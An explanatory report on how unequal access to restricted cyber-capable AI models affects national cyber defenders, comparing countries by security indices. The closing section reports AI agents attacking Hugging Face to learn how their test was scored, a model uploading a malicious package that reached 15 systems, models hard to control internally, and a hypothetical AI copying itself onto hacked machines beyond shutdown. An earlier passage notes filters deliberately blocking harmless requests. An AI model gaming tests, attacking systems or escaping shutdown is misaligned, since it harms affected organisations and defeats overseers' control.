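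Anthropic normally keeps what users send to Mythos models for 30 days to check for misuse. It plans to let eligible organisations store this data themselves. Until then, a team that handles confidential incident reports may be unable to use the models lawfully.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. An applicant has to explain which tests it can't do at the lower tier. A foreign government that wants this access to test its own payment system would therefore have to tell an American company, and probably the US government, a good deal about its plans.

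Price is a smaller obstacle than it was. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview. The weekly code scan in the earlier example would cost $2,000 instead of $6,250, but that is still $104,000 a year, more than twice what most of the national teams in Hountomey and colleagues' survey had for equipment and tools. Anthropic has offered American state, local, tribal and territorial governments up to $15 million in credits, according to StateScoop.

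The table lists the main public bodies that news reports or official statements connect with restricted models.

| Body | What is known |
|---|---|
| CISA (United States) | Full access to Mythos Preview since June |
| AISI (United Kingdom) | Mythos Preview since April, but reportedly not Mythos 5.1 as of September |
| ENISA (European Union) | Testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra since September |
| NATO | Reported access to Mythos since June |
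| CERT-In (India) | Named in June as a possible user |

AISI and ENISA are not national response teams, and nobody has confirmed that CERT-In received the model. Anthropic does not name the members of its programme, so many more teams could have joined since October without the public knowing. It is therefore not publicly known how many of the world's 140 or so national teams have a restricted model.

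### What defenders can do without approval

Anthropic still lets ordinary users do a lot of security work with its public models, including reviewing code, repairing known flaws and sorting alerts. The safeguards mostly hinder defenders who need to prove that a flaw is exploitable or run a test attack. They also block some harmless requests, because Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to stop anything that looked doubtful.

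Another route lets defenders use a model's results without direct access to the model. Since 21 August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that this is less risky because users can't ask the model for anything else, such as an exploit. The company is also helping security firms build Mythos into their products. A ministry could therefore benefit from a restricted model by buying a scanning service, though the service wouldn't help it investigate an intruder.

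Some countries can't use any of these routes. Anthropic and OpenAI publish lists of the countries they serve, and both have left out China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. American sanctions also limit what companies can sell to some governments. In 2025, Anthropic also barred companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries. These rules apply to hospitals in Tehran as well as to the Iranian armed forces. Defenders there can use open-weight models instead.

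### Known access by income group

The next table sorts the countries with reported users of a Mythos model in June 2026 by World Bank income group. It includes the 14 countries reported by the Financial Times, plus the United States and Britain.

| Income group | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| High | Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States | 15 |
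| Upper-middle | None reported | 0 |
| Lower-middle | India | 1 |
| Low | None reported | 0 |

Access went overwhelmingly to rich countries, but most of the World Bank's more than 80 high-income economies aren't on the list. The missing ones include Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which lead the world in everyday use of AI. The Financial Times named no country in Africa, Latin America or the Gulf. Anthropic keeps the full list secret and may have partners in countries such as Brazil, Kenya or Saudi Arabia, so their absence doesn't show that it refused their requests.

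The table also gives equal weight to every country with a user, although the United States had dozens of participants and India fewer than ten. An organisation's home country may not be the main one it protects. Belgium may be listed more because of Swift, which carries payment messages for banks in some 200 countries, than because of anything its government did. The figures also predate the August and October changes, which probably brought in users from more countries.

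### The dispute over restriction

Anthropic restricted Mythos because a model that finds flaws for defenders can find them for criminals. Every additional user also increases the risk that someone will leak or resell access. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker in, independently of the others:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of organisations. With 50 organisations, the chance is about 39%, and with 200 it is about 87%. The 1% is invented, but the risk is real, since the NCSC found that attackers in autumn 2026 were using illegally resold access to commercial models.

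Tight restriction was meant to give defenders a head start, but the same calculation shows that it can work only for a while. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need the most advanced tools, and with that many users a leak is almost certain. In June, it also expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards.

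Critics object that only some defenders got access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), written the day after the June expansion, warned that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American companies for their security. It added that officials without access lack the information they need to prepare. It suggested that "middle powers" negotiate as a group and share what they learn, building on an existing network that includes Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya.

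Others worry about who decides which defenders get access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power, because AI companies now help decide who has the best tools. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A government can at least answer to its voters for such choices, but foreign defenders can't vote for the government that issued the June order. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run this kind of work. Such a body could also hear appeals from countries that companies turn down.

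The further restricted models are ahead of publicly available ones, the more misuse restriction prevents and the more it harms the defenders left out. In one of Anthropic's tests, which measures how often models rediscover known flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%. Claude Opus 5.5, which anyone can use with safeguards on, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off, slightly more than Mythos 5.1. The gap was small for scanning code in the British pilot, but it seems to be large for breaking into whole networks.

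The strongest models may not reach outside defenders. On 24 November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, that these had been hard to control in internal tests, and that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies. If the companies do so, no country's response team would have those models, however good its relations with Washington. The US government might still know more than others about what the models can do, because Anthropic has promised it early access for testing. Other governments would have to prepare for attacks by similarly capable models without having seen their abilities.

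## Which states face advanced AI with older defences

No index shows which countries' defenders use AI and which still rely on older defences. A rough substitute is to sort countries into four groups, based on how well each seems able to defend itself and whether officials or news reports have named a user of a restricted model there. Some countries are probably in the wrong group.

### The two axes

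The map uses the GCI as its indicator of defence capacity, counting Tiers 1 and 2 as stronger defences and Tiers 3 to 5 as weaker ones. The tiers measure commitment, and the published tests don't show that countries with higher scores are better defended. The map still uses the GCI because it covers 194 countries, while better evidence, such as how long systems take to be patched, exists for very few.

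The map measures access by whether a country had a reported user of a Mythos model in June 2026, and 16 countries did. This is a better measure than domestic compute or everyday AI use, because response teams can rent chips abroad and everyday use hardly reflects security work. Its main problem is that Anthropic keeps its list of members secret, so a country with no reported user may well have one.

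| | Reported user of a restricted model | No reported user |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger defences (Tiers 1 and 2) | 15 | 60 |
| Weaker defences (Tiers 3 to 5) | 1 | 118 |

Four in five of the countries with stronger defences had no reported user, so lack of access is not limited to countries with weaker defences.

### Five countries on the map

The e-Governance Academy's *National Cyber Security Index* (NCSI) is a second measure of cyber defence. Its table scores 104 countries from 0 to 100 and also gives each a "digital development level", a measure of how digital the country is. The table is undated but predates August 2026.

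| | Japan | Estonia | Rwanda | New Zealand | Burundi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCI tier (answers from 2023–24) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| NCSI score (before August 2026) | None | 96.67 | 47.50 | 55.00 | None |
| Digital development level (same table) | None | 82.56 | 50.58 | 79.24 | None |
| Reported user of a restricted model | June 2026 | None | None | June 2026 | None |

Japan has stronger defences and reportedly has access to Mythos. *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (Adnkronos, 2026) reports that Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama told reporters the Japanese government and several financial institutions were among the new users. For most of the other countries, the only evidence of access is one unnamed person quoted by the Financial Times. Despite Japan's advantages, reports of unauthorised access at Japanese companies rose sharply in autumn 2026. A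 ministry or bank's use of the model does little to protect a manufacturer that has left an old server online.

Estonia has stronger defences and no reported access. It ranks third in the NCSI, although an Estonian foundation designed that index and may have had Estonia's own institutions in mind. Better evidence is that Estonia has defended itself against a much larger adversary since 2007, when attackers disrupted its banks, media and government websites. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, an Estonian white paper, argues that defence at human speed is no longer enough, and that because the country can't prevent every attack, it should aim to keep attacks from being decisive. Estonia could therefore be an example of a state with excellent pre-AI defences. But its defenders may have joined Anthropic's programme without announcing it, or may benefit from NATO's and ENISA's access.

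Rwanda is in the same group as Estonia, with a GCI score of about 98, but its NCSI score is about half of Estonia's, and its connectivity score in ITU's 2026 index is only 55, the lowest in Tier 1. Good figures on Rwanda's AI compute are lacking, though it probably has little. South Africa's commitment to cybersecurity places it one GCI tier lower, but it has more than 50 data centres, including the continent's largest campus, according to a deputy minister quoted in *Africa urged to cement digital sovereignty* (Tredger, 2026).

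New Zealand is the only country with weaker defences and reported access, but it may not belong in that group. Its cyber security agency co-signed the Five Eyes warning, and its connectivity score is 92. However, it also scores low on the NCSI, behind Ghana and Bangladesh. Because both indices count formal laws and programmes, the low scores could reflect either real gaps in its defences or just fewer of those laws and programmes.

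Burundi has weaker defences and no reported access to frontier AI. Its connectivity score of 25 is the lowest in ITU's index, so attackers can reach relatively few of its systems.

Some countries don't have access to even the ordinary version of Claude. As of April 2026, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude.ai* leaves out Mali, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan and Sudan, all of which are in Tier 3 or 4.

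Another weakness of the map is that it counts only access to American models. China is in Tier 2 with no reported user, and Anthropic doesn't serve it. But *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the American think tank CSIS, says most assessments suggest that China already has models with similar hacking abilities or will have them in just under a year. Chinese government defenders may soon have better tools than their counterparts in most of the countries on the Financial Times' list.

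### Which countries move when the measures change

One way to test the map is to change the weights of the GCI's five pillars. This makes almost no difference to the highest scorers, because they have nearly full marks on every pillar. Ghana scored 99.27, according to MyJoyOnline's *Ghana ranked Tier 1 in Global Cybersecurity Index, setting benchmark for Africa*, so it lost only 0.73 points in total. Even if it lost them all on one pillar, and that pillar then counted for the whole index, Ghana's score would be

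100 × (20 − 0.73) ÷ 20 = 96.35

which is still in Tier 1. A country with the minimum Tier 1 score of 95 could have lost all five points on one pillar. Doubling the weight of that pillar, and shrinking the others equally to make room, would lower its score to 90, so it would stay on the stronger side of the map.

Countries with uneven scores are more sensitive to how the pillars are weighted. Nigeria has 19.52 of the 20 points for law but is only in Tier 3 (Nairametrics, *ITU lists Nigeria among tier-3 countries in Global Cybersecurity Index 2024*, 2024). If law counted for 40 points and the other pillars for 15 each, Nigeria would need a current total of about 81 or higher to reach 85 and move to the stronger side of the map.

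The table shows three other changes that move many more countries. In the second, a country counts as stronger if its NCSI score is at least 60, because that threshold includes 48 of the 104 ranked countries, close to the 49 under the GCI. In the third, a country counts as having access if its digital development level is at least Belgium's, the lowest among the countries with both a reported user and a score.

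| Change | Countries that move |
|---|---|
| Count only GCI Tier 1 as stronger | All 29 Tier 2 countries become weaker, including Canada, Israel, South Africa and Switzerland |
| Use the NCSI instead of the GCI | Weaker: Benin, Egypt, Malta, Mauritius, Mexico, Oman, Qatar, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Togo, Uzbekistan. Stronger: Bulgaria, Chile, Dominican Republic, Kyrgyzstan, Latvia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Tunisia, Ukraine |
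| Use digital development instead of reported users | Gain access: Austria, China, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Lithuania, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Singapore |

Swapping the indices moves 21 of the 104 countries. Eight of the 11 that fall are in Africa or the Gulf, while six of the ten that rise are in Europe. One possible reason is that many European governments have adopted, or are adopting, EU cybersecurity laws that create the kinds of bodies that count towards a country's NCSI score. None of the countries with reported access moves.

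Saudi Arabia's ranking depends almost entirely on the index used. It is in Tier 1 of the GCI but 50th in the NCSI. It also came first for the third year running in the 2026 cybersecurity ranking by IMD, a Swiss business school. The Saudi government's own cybersecurity agency, the National Cybersecurity Authority, announced that result in *Saudi Arabia Maintains its Leadership in Global Cybersecurity Ranking* (2026).

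A country can also move quickly within one index. Albania was 12th in the NCSI table with 85.00, but the e-Governance Academy's *Albania* (2026) now ranks it first with 98.33. Albanian officials sent in four updates between March and August. Some of the rise may reflect reforms after the 2022 attacks, since Albania set up a cybersecurity committee of ministries in July 2022 and passed a new law in 2024. But the NCSI awards points for documents such as these, so a perfect score for policy doesn't show that Albania would now notice an intruder sooner than the 14 months it took last time.

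### Firm placements, guesses and gaps

Placements on the defence axis are firmest for the 83 countries that both indices put on the same side. Both rate 38 of these countries as stronger. Eleven of the 38 have reported users, and the other 27, including Denmark, Estonia, Poland and Singapore, have none. Both indices rate the remaining 45 as weaker, and of these only New Zealand has a reported user.

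The other 44 states are the most likely to be facing advanced AI with weak and probably older defences. They include Angola, Haiti, Iraq and Uganda, as well as Costa Rica and Vanuatu, where cyberattacks disabled government systems in 2022. Kuwait is also among them, although it is rich and has one of the world's highest connectivity scores. But the two indices share many faults, so even these placements are reliable only as judgements about laws and institutions.

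The access placements of the United States, Britain and Japan are fairly firm because officials or detailed reports support them. Every entry under "no reported user" is partly a guess. The defence placements of the 21 countries that move are also partly guesses.

Another 90 countries, including India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, South Africa and Tanzania, have a GCI tier but no score in the NCSI table. Lani's *Building cyber resilience* reports that the NCSI now covers 154 countries, so the gap is shrinking. But nearly all countries lack public data on whether the response team uses AI, how quickly organisations install patches, or whether their backups work.

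### Whether a few vendors can protect everyone

Access to frontier AI may matter less than it appears to from the map. A hospital in Burundi runs much the same operating systems and browsers as one in Belgium. If Microsoft uses a restricted model to find and repair a flaw in Windows, both hospitals can install the fix, whether or not they have access to the model.

Anthropic chose its partners partly on this basis. Many of those it added in June are companies or non-profits whose code governments and other organisations around the world rely on. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026), who heads the Linux Foundation, makes a similar case for open-source software. Anyone can use and modify this software, and volunteers often maintain it. The foundation supports many open-source projects, and Zemlin points out that hospitals, banks and telecoms companies all depend on them. Anthropic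 committed up to $100 million in free use of its model to Project Glasswing, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups and the Apache Software Foundation.

Both organisations have an interest in presenting the project favourably, and the Linux Foundation received part of the money. But the argument is strong for widely used products. Even if a Burundian response team had its own restricted model and found a flaw in Windows, it would still have to report the flaw to Microsoft and wait for the patch.

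The benefit depends on people installing the fix. Suppose a vendor repairs a flaw that affects 1,000 systems in each of two countries:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that still receive updates | 900 | 600 |
| Share of those patched within a week | 80% | 30% |
| Systems protected after a week | 720 | 180 |
| Systems still vulnerable | 280 | 820 |

The same fix protects four times as many systems in country A as in country B, and it may make country B less safe for a while. If only the vendor knew about the flaw, all 1,000 of country B's systems were fairly safe before the fix came out. Now attackers can learn of the flaw from the fix and look for the 820 systems that are still vulnerable.

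In 2017, the WannaCry worm hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England, even though Microsoft had released a patch about two months before the worm began to spread, according to Chatham House. Poorer countries would probably take longer to install such a patch than Britain, which was rich and had a well-staffed national agency.

Vendors abroad also can't repair software that a country has written for itself, such as a tax portal or a land registry. In the British pilot, government teams found the flaw in their digital service by scanning the code themselves. Access to a good model matters most for securing this kind of software and for investigating intruders, because a country can't rely on vendors' patches for either. A public or open-weight model may be enough to scan the code.

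The supply of fixes is also limited. Zemlin writes that open-source maintainers were already strained by bug reports, many written by AI. He calls the current transition the most dangerous period, because attackers could gain an advantage before the software industry adapts. Anthropic says it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed. But its plans focus on the software industry, and it hasn't explained how it would help a provincial hospital with no technical staff.

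Most of the AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC saw in autumn 2026 used forgotten access keys. Each organisation has to find and cancel its own, so neither shared fixes nor restricted models would have stopped these attacks.

### Access, institutions or joint action

Tuhu Nugraha's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma*, published in Modern Diplomacy, emphasises weaker states' lack of early access to AI models. It argues that some countries can test a dangerous model before similar ones spread, while the rest find out what it can do only afterwards. Countries in the Global South also have little say over which risks developers consider acceptable. Nugraha wants them to bargain together and share an early-warning system for sectors such as banking, energy and telecoms.

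*The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) says Mythos raises questions about institutional capacity as well as access. Jili, a researcher at Georgetown University, had already questioned training as the usual remedy in an April essay, *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, which draws on research in Kenya. The essay describes how Chinese companies build much of Africa's digital infrastructure, American companies control most of the platforms and operating systems, and African telecoms companies run their services on foreign equipment. Training more Kenyans in cybersecurity doesn't change who controls this technology, and may mainly prepare them for lower-value jobs in the same system.

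Jili's argument is good on economic dependence but less convincing on defence, because a trained administrator can install a patch or cancel a stolen password no matter who owns the platform. The argument matters more when the owner withdraws a service, as Anthropic had to do in June.

Chatham House recommends that countries act together by sharing information about threats, creating rapid response teams that work across borders, and setting up private channels for emergencies in places such as Switzerland or Singapore. A country could instead side with the United States or China, for example by offering an AI company public data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access. Chatham House warns that such a deal wouldn't guarantee the country the best models in a crisis, and that building AI infrastructure does little for cyber defence.

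This advice suits "middle powers" such as Britain and Japan, which have agencies and information to contribute. Burundi has much less to offer. Joint action could spare small states some work, such as analysing new malware, but they would still have to install patches themselves.

The earlier code-scanning example allows a rough comparison of access and staff. One qualified person found 20 real flaws a week with the paid frontier model and eight with the open one. A second person would raise the open model's total to 16, so on those assumptions better access is worth slightly more than doubling the staff. But neither model produces anything useful if nobody can check the findings. Many of the weakest states are already short of qualified people, so they probably need staff first. A country like Estonia already has skilled people and may be limited more by access.

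### If an AI system attacked on its own

All of this assumes that people choose the targets. Criminals prefer victims who can pay, which gives poor countries some protection. An AI system acting against its operators' intent might not be trying to get money. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, and the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded reached the 15 systems that installed it. In such cases a country's risk would depend less on its wealth and more on its exposure, including which software it uses.

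If the attacking AI system were running on its developer's computers, the developer could switch it off, so a small country might benefit most from having a contact at the company who can be reached at night. The developer might also withdraw the model from customers while it investigated, so defenders who relied on it could lose access during the emergency.

If an AI system had copied itself onto hacked machines around the world, no single company could switch it off. The owners of those machines would have to find and clean them, with help from their national incident response teams. Copies could survive longest in countries where the team has no reliable phone and nobody monitors the networks. Richer countries would have a selfish reason to help, since the system could keep attacking them from there.

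National data can't show how well any country would cope with intrusions involving AI. No known case has disrupted a whole country, and most governments haven't published a count of these intrusions. In the Indian cases, none of the affected organisations noticed the AI system. A government could test whether its own ministries would do better by running a supervised AI agent against them and measuring how long they take to detect it, but neither the GCI nor the NCSI reports results from such a test.
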